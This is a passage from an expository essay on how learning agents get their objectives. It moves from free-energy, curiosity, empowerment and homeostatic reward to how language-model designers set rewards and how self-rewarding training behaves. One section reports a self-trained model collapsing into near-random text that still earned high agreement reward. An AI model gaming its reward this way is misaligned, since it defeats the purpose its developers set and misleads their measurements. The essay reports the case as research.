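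*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the animal's model. If the model gives darkness a probability of 0.1, the animal's surprise in the dark room is 2.30. In the street, where the model gives each sight a probability of 0.225, its surprise is 1.49, so it leaves the room. Some cave animals expect darkness, so they stay in it.

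This reply works only if the animal keeps expecting light. If its model learned from the room in the usual way, the probability of darkness would rise towards 1 and the surprise would disappear. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* proposes that the expectation is maintained by prior beliefs, some of them innate, such as aversions to low blood sugar and dehydration. But then the rule does refer to things in the world. An animal built to "expect" food, water and warmth has the equivalent of innate rewards for them.

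Thornton, the information theorist, imagines four camera robots in a football stadium to show how much behaviour depends on these expectations. All four minimise surprise, and each sees a pink blob. The first expects solid objects in ordinary light, so it moves around to get a sharper view and crashes into a barrier. The second expects blobs, so it does nothing. The third expects textured surfaces, so it wanders until it is in front of a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth has human expectations, so it recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

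Friston argues that for each environment, one model has the lowest average surprise, and that natural selection will favour it. The philosopher Clark doubts this, because many well-adapted species can share one woodland. Even if Friston is right, selection would supply the model's specific content, just as it would supply a list of innate rewards.

Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem*, add the philosopher Colin Klein's objection that predicting hunger is different from being moved by it. Someone lying in the dark can accurately predict that they will get hungrier and then die. A thirsty agent that predicts it will drink can remove the prediction error either by drinking or by predicting that it won't. If nothing could revise the prediction, the agent would have to drink, but people do go without water during religious fasts and hunger strikes. Sun and Firestone also worry that "we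 leave because we predict that we will leave" could explain any behaviour. Postman had the same worry about the law of effect.

### Looking further ahead

A different reply is that an agent can reduce its surprise in the long run by learning about the world now. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an agent should therefore choose the plan with the lowest expected free energy:

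G = E[−ln P(o)] − expected information gain

P(o) is the probability of an observation under the agent's built-in preferences, so the first term is low when a plan leads to preferred observations. The information gain is how much the agent expects the observations to change its beliefs.

Suppose there is food to the left or the right of a dark room, with equal probability. The agent can stay in the room, where it finds no food, or look on the left. Looking always reveals where the food is, so the information gain is ln 2, or 0.69. The result depends on the preferences:

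| Preferred probability of food | G for staying | G for looking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.51 | Look |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.00 | Look |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.51 | Stay |

The agent in the middle row has no preference about food but still leaves the room to learn something, which answers the original objection. Once it knows where the food is, though, it has nothing more to learn. G is then 0.69 whether it eats or not, so only the agent in the top row has a reason to eat.

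Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, accepts that these preferences work much like an ordinary reward function in practice. They usually stay constant while the agent runs, according to *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024). *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) tried starting an agent with no preference about the task, only a preference for whatever it could predict. Under the standard formula, this brought back the dark room problem. Making the agent seek information instead required changing a scaling parameter.

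Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain in detail why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry. They regard the free energy principle as a framework for producing testable hypotheses, not as a hypothesis itself. That is a fair defence of the mathematics. But the framework needs an agent's preferences to be specified separately, so its success can't show that an agent could do without them.

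### Curiosity and television static

Since the prospect of learning gets the agent out of the dark room, perhaps curiosity could be the whole objective. The simplest version rewards an agent for being wrong:

reward = |what happened − what the agent predicted|

This agent seeks out whatever it can't predict, so a television showing random static will hold its attention forever. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber developed the theory behind a better version, which rewards learning progress:

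reward = error before learning − error after learning

| What the agent looks at | Error before | Error after | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New puzzle | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Random static | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The first agent watches the static. The second works on the puzzle, and loses interest when it has nothing more to learn from it.

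In practice, prediction errors fluctuate, so a lucky run of predictions can look like progress. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes a way to filter out noise. A network learns to guess which action led from one observation to the next, and the agent's curiosity uses only the features this network needs. These features mostly represent things the agent can affect, so they leave out television static. The filter would presumably help less if the agent could change what's on the screen with a remote control.

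The behavior of a curious agent also depends on what counts as learning. An agent that sees which of six faces a fair die lands on gains ln 6, or about 1.79 nats, of information. If this counts as learning, the agent can collect the same reward from every throw indefinitely, but if only learning about the die itself counts, it will stop throwing once it knows that the die is fair.

Neither version favours useful knowledge. An agent could make steady progress in memorising the cracks in a wall while it starved. In the worm experiment described earlier, the best reward function put a large weight on not repeating actions and a smaller one on eating. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, observe that curiosity signals usually supplement an external reward rather than replace it, so the question of where rewards come from remains partly open.

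### Keeping options open

Another general objective is to have as much influence as possible over what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of this in 2005 and called it empowerment:

empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

A is the agent's action, s is its current state and S′ is what it observes next. I is the mutual information, which measures how well someone could work out the action from the observation. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. *Empowerment* (2013) explains that the measure combines control with perception, so an effect the agent can't sense adds nothing.

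If each action has only one possible result from the agent's current position, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. An agent that can move in four directions on a grid can reach four places from an open square, so its empowerment there is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave it where it is, so there are three possible results and its empowerment is 1.58 bits. It has 1 bit in a dead end and none in a locked crate. An agent that seeks empowerment will leave the corner for open ground. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) connects the idea to the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster's maxim that one should always act to increase the number of choices.

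The measure depends on how far ahead the agent looks. In one of Belikov's examples, an agent makes two choices, each 0 or 1, and then sees a 1 only if they differed. If it chooses at random and forgets its first choice, neither choice alone gives it any information about the result. Its influence is zero when measured one step at a time, but 1 bit when measured over both steps. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) explains that the original definition allows for this by using sequences of actions. But an agent with four possible moves has more than a million possible ten-step sequences. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes the exact calculation as notoriously computationally demanding, and researchers usually use approximations instead.

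Empowerment is an attractive objective because it can make food valuable without including food in the formula. A starving animal moves weakly and clumsily, and a dead one has no influence over anything. Belikov suggests simulating this by making an agent's movements less reliable as its energy runs down, which gives an agent that seeks empowerment a reason to find food. This is the best case for a general objective, because the value of food comes from how the body works. However, the agent still has to discover that eating restores its control, and plan far enough ahead to eat in time. Like any learner without innate fears, it may also be killed by the first predator it meets.

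Kiefer discusses a related proposal, the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards variety itself. If we count only the variety of actions, an agent that picks at random among four moves receives a reward of ln 4, or 1.39, per step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an agent that lives forever receives a discounted total of 13.9, while one that dies receives nothing further. The agent therefore eats so that it can keep exploring, whereas the usual idea is that exploration evolved as a way to get food. Kiefer argues that the agent's goal-directed behaviour depends on a hidden "survival instinct", which comes from how the modeller divides the system into actions and states.

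Maximizing empowerment can also trap an agent, as the television does. A dial with 1,000 settings gives an agent about 10 bits of empowerment, five times as much as an open square, so the agent stays with the dial. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy". Two agents can get stuck on each other in the same way. If each of 1,000 messages gets its own predictable reply, both agents have about 10 bits of influence, even if the messages mean nothing. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out that empowerment measures what is possible, not how rewarding it is.

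Something also has to define what counts as a different result. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a "sensor" matrix selects the parts of the future that the agent tries to control. The dial is worth nothing if the sensor measures only the agent's position, but 10 bits if it measures the dial's setting. The formula is the same for both agents, but whoever chooses the sensor decides which differences count, much as Quine's innate spacing of qualities determines which things are alike.

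### Who fixes the set point?

Instead of trying to derive food and warmth from something more general, a formula could leave a place for them. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe the body as a list of quantities, such as temperature and blood sugar. Each has a set point, the level that the body defends. The drive, D, is the distance from the set points, and the reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

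r = D(before) − D(after)

With a set point of 10, going from 4 to 7 gives a reward of 6 − 3 = 3. Going from 9 to 12 gives a reward of 1 − 2 = −1, although the body gains the same 3 units.

The full version has two adjustable powers:

D = (sum of |set point − level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single quantity is the square of its gap from the target. If the target is 10, going from 4 to 7 gives a reward of 36 − 9 = 27, while going from 7 to 10 gives only 9. This fits the finding that food is more rewarding to hungrier animals.

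Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises these rewards also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time, provided it discounts the future. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on where the animal starts and ends. An animal that goes straight from 4 to 10 earns 6. One that drops to 0 and then rises to 10 earns −4 + 10, which is also 6, even though it nearly starved. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the second animal earns only −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5, so eating early earns more.

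The theory also accounts for actions that prevent a need from arising. In one experiment, animals got a cue before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without any alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, which showed that they had learned to warm up in advance. Simulated agents with the drive-reduction reward learned the same response.

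Other findings fit less well. Animals keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals will consume saccharin, which has no nutritional value. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste to estimate how much a food will reduce the drive, so a sweet taste can mislead it. But this requires the brain to link sweetness with blood sugar, and if that link is innate, sweetness is again a built-in reward. Juechems and Summerfield accept that animals do some things purely because they like them, whatever their set points.

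Something has to fix the set points, as with any normal level. If the set point were 4 instead of 10, going from 4 to 7 would give a reward of −3. Keramati and Gutkin point out that the drive can also be interpreted as surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability of finding the animal in its current condition. A set point for blood sugar and an innate expectation of normal blood sugar then describe the same built-in content.

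Juechems and Summerfield think it safe to assume that the set points for hunger and thirst are innate. They extend the theory to goals that can't be innate, such as becoming a lawyer. A student with this goal can count good exam results as progress towards it. Similarly, some taxi drivers stop work once they have earned a certain amount, even on days when customers are plentiful. But if reward is progress towards a goal, the theory can't use reward to explain why someone chose that goal without being circular. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that some goals begin as steps towards simpler needs and others come from friends or advertising, but they admit that they don't know how people set goals.

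### An agent that chooses its goals

The psychologist Samuel Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a rule for this choice. His agent works on two levels. On the lower level it has a goal, gets a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise, and learns how to get there in the ordinary way. On the upper level it chooses the goal. Gershman calls the quantity that guides this choice a subjective function, because it depends on the agent's own condition, including what it has learned so far. His main example is the expected prediction error:

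U = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

Each δ is the same kind of error that taught the mouse about the sound and the cheese. Writing V̂ for the agent's estimate of a state's value, the first two terms are:

δ₀ + γδ₁ = (r₀ + γV̂₁ − V̂₀) + γ(r₁ + γV̂₂ − V̂₁) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V̂₂ − V̂₀

V̂₁ has cancelled out, and the third term will cancel V̂₂. If the estimates stay fixed during the calculation and don't grow without limit, all that remains is the true value, V, minus the estimate at the start:

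U = V − V̂

The agent is therefore attracted to goals that will turn out better than it thinks. Suppose it has four to choose from. The last column shows a mixed score that Gershman also considers, αV + (1 − α)U, with α at 0.2:

| Goal | True value | Estimated value | Expected prediction error | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the door | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Climb the wall | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
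| Jump over the house | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outrun the dog | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.30 |

Gershman's agent climbs the wall, whereas an agent that only maximised value would walk to the door every time. As Gershman's agent practises, its estimate rises to 0.6, the expected prediction error falls to zero, and the agent looks for something new. The mixed score for climbing the wall falls to 0.12, so the agent goes back to the door if it finds no better goal.

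Gershman sets out five criteria for a good subjective function:

1. The agent should cover a wide range of goals and not cycle among a few. Expected prediction error helps because a goal loses its appeal once the agent has mastered it.
2. It should expand that range efficiently, by choosing goals it can achieve and moving on promptly. Goals that are too easy or too hard both score about zero.
3. It should be able to reuse its existing machinery. Reinforcement learners already compute prediction errors.
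4. It should find it hard to cheat by deceiving itself. If the agent made everything rewarding, its estimates would catch up and the errors would vanish. If it learned more slowly in order to stay surprised, Gershman argues, it would get less value.
5. The choice should not depend much on how the designer describes the agent's state, for example on whether the description includes hunger.

He argues for the first four but only asserts the fifth in his conclusion. The fourth is also doubtful. An agent that halved all its estimates would still rank its options in the same order, so it could act just as well while always doing better than it estimated. Walking to the door would then score 0.45 without any practice.

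A harder problem is that the agent doesn't know the true values in the table. If it knew that climbing the wall was worth 0.6, its estimate would already be 0.6. It has to predict its own errors some other way, perhaps from how quickly it improved at similar goals. Gershman recognises that the upper level must anticipate which goals will bring good surprises, and says the proposal is not yet a fully worked-out algorithm.

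Some behaviour fits the idea. In one study, four- and five-year-olds could take a pencil within easy reach or jump for a higher one. Most took the easy one when an adult asked them to fetch a pencil, but they tended to jump when the adult asked them to play a game to get it. In gambling tasks, people's momentary happiness closely follows their recent prediction errors. Learning progress could also explain the children's choices, but an agent rewarded for any large error, or any reduction in error, may pursue disappointing goals such as outrunning the dog, while Gershman's agent avoids them.

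The theory's flexibility also makes it harder to test. It predicts that people will avoid information when they overestimate how good their prospects are and seek it when they underestimate them. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate the risk and avoid the test. Pigeons, by contrast, will give up half their food for a light that signals early whether food is coming. Gershman suggests that the pigeons' estimates are too low because the delay before the food makes its value harder to judge. The preference is strongest when the delay is long, which supports this explanation, but a strict test would measure the estimates separately.

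### Does choosing goals end the regress?

Gershman's agent chooses its own rewards for particular goals, but the rule it uses to choose them is built in. The agent never learned to seek expected prediction error, and it has no way to discover that another rule would be better. Gershman says that, in a narrow technical sense, any subjective function is as good as any other within his framework. A designer applies Gershman's five criteria from outside the agent, and evolution could apply something similar to animals.

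Gershman also notes that his two levels can be rewritten as one ordinary learning problem with a single fixed reward function, if the state includes the agent's own condition and current goal. He prefers two levels because the agent can learn more easily once it has settled on a goal. The two levels make the built-in evaluator more abstract but don't remove it. This evaluator answers de Font-Reaulx's objection that acquiring a goal needs some target, because it provides a target without specifying any particular goal.

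A rule that drops mastered goals works for climbing a wall or solving a puzzle, but an animal has to keep eating even after it has mastered getting food. In the example, the mixed score leaves a mastered goal with a fifth of its value, which may be too little for eating to compete with a steady supply of new games. Gershman mentions a man who set a record by visiting 46,495 pubs. The rule could explain why someone adopts such a goal, but it would have to be combined with hunger to explain why he also ate.

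### Several objectives at once

One general objective can sometimes make up for the faults of another. Belikov describes a method that rewards an agent for learning skills that an observer can tell apart by the states they lead to. An agent at the centre of a disc can earn this reward by taking one small step in a different direction for each skill, without exploring the rest of the disc. Adding a reward for novelty would push it outwards. For an agent that draws pictures, Belikov proposes combining rewards for empowerment, visual structure and diversity with a penalty for pointless changes. Someone still has to choose the weights of these four terms, and Belikov warns that the agent might still produce barcodes.

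Belikov thinks that no reward based on information is likely to solve the problem of toys by itself. People who love video games eventually stop playing because they have to eat, so the solution may have to come from the body and the surroundings. Belikov proposes testing this in a simulated world of predators and prey, where food restores energy but gives no direct reward, and low energy makes movement weaker and less precise. The world would also contain toys and sources of noise as distractions. Since an agent might chase prey only because the chase is interesting, the plan includes a comparison in which energy has no effect on movement. As of September 2026, the test was still a plan and had no results.

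## How do the designers of AI systems supply objectives, and can machines discover them?

Even with a general objective such as empowerment, someone must decide which differences count. Companies that build language models make several such decisions, because they train each model in stages and use a different standard of success for each stage.

### Four standards for one model

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, as described earlier, using text and a loss that designers chose. The model becomes good at continuing text, but it may follow a question with more questions. Designers therefore train it further on examples of helpful replies, usually with the same loss, and whoever writes or selects those replies decides what counts as helpful.

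It is often easier to recognise a good reply than to write one, so designers also ask people to compare replies. A second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score, r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

loss = −ln P(the choice that the person made)

Suppose somebody asks how to descale a kettle. Reply A is two clear sentences about vinegar, and reply B is a long lecture on hard water. The reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.35 that a person will prefer A. The person does prefer A, so the loss is 1.04. If one update moves the scores directly against the slope of the loss, with a learning rate of 1, A rises to 0.85 and B falls to 0.15. The probability of preferring A is now 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. A real update changes the network's weights, so it also changes the scores of replies that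 nobody has compared. Adding 10 to both scores would leave the loss the same, so the reward model learns how replies compare but not whether any of them is good enough.

The language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point:

objective = average score − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) calculate the best possible result with a standard formula, which multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(score/β) and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. If the model began equally likely to give either kettle reply, it would end up giving A 80 per cent of the time with β at 0.5, and 99.9 per cent of the time with β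 at 0.1.

This reward function is learned from people's choices, but those choices and the loss on them are not learned. The company also decides whom to ask and how to instruct them. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang et al., 2025) adds that collecting these choices is expensive and can introduce bias.

A language model can make the comparisons instead. Anthropic introduced a version of this, called constitutional AI, in 2022. Its researchers wrote a list of principles, and a model picked whichever of two replies followed them better. The researchers then trained a reward model on those choices, as they would on human ones. A rubric is more specific than a list of principles and gives points for particular features of a reply. For a question about chest pain, it might give 3 points for advising the person to call an ambulance and 2 for asking about other symptoms.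 The designers set the principles or the points, but the judging model interprets a word like "harmful" using what it has already learned, mostly from other people's text.

For mathematics and programming, a short program can score the model's answers. It compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. A common method samples several answers to a problem and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and one answer in four is right, it gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the others get −0.25. If all four are wrong, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

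He and colleagues argue that such checks scale well because checking is often much easier than solving. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that Lean, a proof checker, can verify in seconds. Lean also does not become less reliable as the model improves. People still choose the problems and write the tests, and a program can pass every test but still fail on a case nobody included.

Models can write problems too. In a system called R-Zero, one model proposes problems and another tries to solve them. The designers set the proposer's reward to be highest when the solver is about 50 per cent certain, so the proposer avoids problems that are too easy or too hard, as Gershman's goal-choosing agent does.

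### Searching for a loss function

People chose the loss in all these stages. An automated search can also choose one by comparing how well learners perform when trained with different loss functions.

Suppose a learner controls a dial that starts at 0. Its performance is −(w − 3)², where w is the dial's final setting, so 3 is best. The learner never receives this number. It reduces a loss of (w − c)² instead, and has time for one update, which moves the dial halfway to c. An outer process adjusts c by following the slope of the final performance:

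| Round | c | Final setting | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | −2.25 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.25 | −0.56 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 2.63 | −0.14 |

The best setting is 3, but the search approaches c = 6 because the learner's single update takes it only halfway to c. A second update would take the same learner past 3 to 4.5. The loss that the search finds is therefore fitted to a particular learner, just as the best reward in the worm experiment compensated for that agent's faulty model. The search arrived at 6 by using the 3, which was supplied from outside.

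OpenAI used a neural network as the loss function in Evolved Policy Gradients, a 2018 method. In the inner loop, an agent learned one task from scratch by reducing the current loss. The outer loop measured the agent's return, then adjusted the loss network to produce higher returns. In one experiment, the researchers evolved a loss that helped simulated ants learn to walk to targets on the right half of an arena. When they froze the loss and put a target on the left, new ants learned to walk left. Ants controlled by a rival method, which had learned a policy directly, kept walking right.

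The learned loss also trained agents faster than a standard hand-written algorithm in some tests. But it worked for only one small family of tasks at a time. OpenAI didn't expect a loss evolved for walking to be useful for playing Space Invaders, although hand-written losses work for both. Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* instead represented the loss as a graph of mathematical operations, so that people could read the result and apply it more widely.

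*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) called it an open question whether a search could find alternatives to basic ideas such as value functions. Five years later, an overlapping team at Google DeepMind published a much stronger system, DiscoRL, in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). Its agents make the usual predictions and some extra ones that have no assigned meaning. A "meta-network" takes an agent's predictions and rewards and produces the loss for the agent's policy and predictions. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its learning rule is random at first. The team trained a large population of agents with it, each in its own environment, and calculated how a small change to the meta-network would improve the agents' performance, which is the slope from the dial example on a far larger scale.

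Researchers first discovered a rule using 57 Atari games, then used it unchanged to train new agents on two other sets of tasks. They discovered a second version using all 103 environments and tested it on further games such as NetHack and Sokoban. The discovered rules beat or matched the best existing algorithms on several difficult benchmarks, and discovery worked better with more, and more varied, environments. Some of the agents' extra predictions anticipated large rewards or how random the agents' choices were about to become, although nobody had told the agents to predict either.

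The researchers searched for a way to turn rewards and predictions into updates, within the form they had given the meta-network. The rewards came from the games and weren't part of the search. If the researchers had reversed the sign of every score, they would have been searching, by the same method, for a rule that trains agents to lose.

Language models can now search through learning rules written as code. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus rewrite and combine whole update rules for ten generations. They banned familiar mechanisms, including the prediction errors the mouse used to learn about the cheese, to see whether anything new would emerge. Each candidate went through 25 complete training runs on five control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Its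 fitness was the average of its best returns after rescaling, and it survived if that fitness was at least the average for its population.

The best rules from GPT-5.2 reached a fitness of 0.65 to 0.69, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for Claude, and after further tuning they were competitive with standard algorithms. The network design, optimiser, training loop and task rewards stayed fixed. The system extends REvolve, which used language models to evolve reward functions. REvolve's search still needed some measure of the behaviour that each reward function produced.

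### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

All these searches relied on returns from an environment. Some researchers have instead tried to reward a language model using only its own outputs.

Zhao and colleagues reward a model for "self-certainty", which measures how far its next-word probabilities are from uniform. For each position in an answer, with V words in the vocabulary, it is:

self-certainty = −(1/V) × sum over all words of ln(V × probability of the word)

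The reward is the average over the model's whole answer, and calculating it doesn't require the correct answer. With a vocabulary of two words, a model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 gets a reward of 0, one that gives 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.51, and one that gives 0.99 and 0.01 gets 1.61.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 7,500 mathematics problems with this reward. For comparison, they also rewarded it for correct answers, and for agreeing with the most common of its own answers. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved:

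| Reward | School maths | Competition maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 |
| Correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

When trained on self-certainty instead of right answers, the model improved nearly as much in mathematics as it did with right answers, and it improved more in programming, which wasn't part of the training. A model half the size went from 0.2 per cent to 71.1 per cent on school maths. The smaller model had been producing repetitive text, and the training seems to have made its existing knowledge usable, since it could hardly have learned arithmetic by becoming more confident.

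*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) likewise rewards confident outputs. Many curiosity methods do the opposite and reward variety. Curiosity suits a learner that has not yet found anything good, while rewarding confidence makes sense only if the learner's most probable answers are already better than its others. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) states that the model must already give good solutions a useful share of probability, and that its confidence must correlate with correctness on the problems in question.

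### Why a wrong vote can still help

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for agreement among its own answers. They sampled 64 answers to each problem, treated the most common one as correct, and gave a reward of 1 to answers that matched it and 0 to the rest. They trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers. A Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion parameters improved from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024, a difficult competition for American school students. Its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent.

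On AIME, the vote initially picked the right answer 37 per cent of the time, yet 92 per cent of the individual rewards were correct. For example, suppose the right answer is 7 and the model gives ten answers: 12 three times, 7 once, and six other numbers once each. The vote wrongly picks 12, but the other six wrong answers still correctly get 0, so six of the ten rewards are correct.

Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit", but it doesn't fully explain the improvement. In the example, only the wrong answer, 12, receives positive rewards, so training on this problem alone would make the model more likely to output 12.

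*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a better explanation. All problems share the same weights, and each update adds up the changes from a whole batch. In the models measured, a problem's own contribution made up less than 1 per cent of the resulting change in its answer. If the correct parts of the changes point in the same direction and the errors point in unrelated ones, the correct parts from 100 problems add up to 100 units and the errors to only about 10. In one batch, the vote was wrong on 76 problems, but the update still made correct answers more likely on 82 per cent of them.

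Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting the rewards. Reversing up to 30 per cent of them at random left the direction of the update intact. Reversing the same share systematically, by targeting the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, ruined it. The frequency of errors therefore matters less than whether they share a pattern, so a widespread misconception would do much more harm than many unrelated slips.

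More voting can't correct an error if the model gives a wrong answer more often than the right one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this kind of error from one caused by chance. If a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and a wrong one 35 per cent, a small sample may pick the wrong one by chance, and a larger sample will usually fix this. If the percentages are reversed, a larger sample makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

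### How the training collapses

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding it when its answer matched the most common answer among its own attempts. Its test scores at first rose as fast as they did in training with correct answers. They peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the final score reached with correct answers, and then fell sharply while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question, which earned a high reward because its attempts agreed.

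He and colleagues show why the process cannot correct itself. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers to a problem agree on one number. Using the earlier formula with β at 1, a reward of 1 for that number multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.72. If each round of training reached its best possible result, the share would rise from 40 per cent to 64, 83 and then 93 per cent. A real update moves the share only part of the way, but in the same direction, and the calculation is the same whether the number is right or wrong.

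Researchers trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for confidence in its answers. Its preferred answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on only three problems. On the other 22, it became more confident in the answer it had initially preferred.

They also compared five rewards of this kind on a larger set of problems and found that the faults depended on the formula. One reward was the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its words. If every word has a probability of 0.9, a ten-word answer has a probability of about 0.35 and a hundred-word answer about 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short answers. Rewards for low average uncertainty per word led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict. Self-certainty and majority voting lasted longest, but even with the most stable settings, performance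 collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, also found that confidence can keep rising while accuracy falls. They kept accuracy up for longer by comparing confidence in several parts of an answer and discarding doubtful cases. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. This works, but it again relies on an outside standard of correctness.

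### Rewards from a coin toss

If a model already has most of the knowledge it needs, even an uninformative reward might bring some of it out. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises a dispute that began when researchers gave a Qwen mathematics model random rewards. Its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Other model families improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model's pretraining data included the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model from Meta.

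Memorised tests can't fully explain the gains from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and copies of OLMo-2, an open model, saved at different points in its training. Early copies hardly improved even with correct rewards. Copies from later in pretraining improved with correct rewards but little with random ones. After mid-training, a further stage on selected, higher-quality text, some runs with random rewards made large gains.

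The improvement depended on the learner. The researchers trained two copies of it on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards, one copy from the end of pretraining and the other from early in mid-training. On answers written by the later copy, the earlier one gained an average of 2.9 percentage points over 16 runs, and the later one gained 13.7. In another test, the researchers replaced the questions with random text. Accuracy in the best run rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent when the instruction to solve a maths problem remained, but without the instruction accuracy never rose above 23 per cent.

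The largest figures should be interpreted with care, because they come from the best of 16 or 32 runs, and the researchers needed the right answers to tell which run was best. In effect, the researchers were an outer process that selected among learners. The average gain doesn't depend on that selection. It fits the weaker conclusion of the regress argument, that something already in place must explain why changes tend to be improvements. In this case, the explanation is what the model learned before the random rewards began.

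Rewards from a model's own answers can do more than reinforce its initial preferences. After training, Zuo and colleagues' models scored higher on average than the original models did by voting, so learning from some problems must have helped with others. An experiment by He and colleagues showed this directly: after training on problems it had got wrong, a model solved two problems it hadn't trained on. But prior knowledge still limited the gains. A small Qwen model improved by 45.4 points on the easiest of five levels of competition problems, and by 16.8 on the hardest. Wilson and colleagues found that training with correct answers still gave better final results.

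### Standards that nobody wrote down

These results support the broader view that models learn human standards from pretraining on text written by people. People correct each other's sums, review films, apologise, and complain about unfair treatment. To predict such text well, a model has to learn what people count as a mistake, a good film or an insult, even though no designer listed these standards and the next-word loss doesn't refer to them. That would explain how a page of principles can guide a judging model, and how a reward for confidence can improve a model's arithmetic.

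The experiments support this most clearly for mathematics and programming, where researchers can check the answers. The argument is less direct for moral and social standards. Human text also contains cruelty and bad advice, and the loss rewards predicting a cruel comment as much as a kind one. Pretraining can therefore teach a model how people judge things without making it act on any particular judgement. Designers select among the standards in human text when they choose the training text and in later stages of training. For example, people selected the mixture of mid-training text that prepared OLMo-2 to benefit from random rewards.

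### Which systems learned an objective?

A system has learned an objective if training or an automated search produced the score that its inner learner tries to improve. By that test, several of these systems have, but in each case something else guided the learning:

| System | What it learned | What remained fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on preferences | A score for replies | People's choices and the loss for predicting them |
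| Model judging by a constitution | How to apply the principles, mostly from pretraining | The written principles, and the next-word loss in pretraining |
| Evolved Policy Gradients | A loss for one family of tasks | The return on those tasks |
| DiscoRL | A loss that works across many games | The rewards in the games used for discovery |
| Sygkounas and colleagues' search | An update rule, including its loss | The average of the best returns on five tasks |
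| Self-certainty reward | No new objective | The self-certainty formula |
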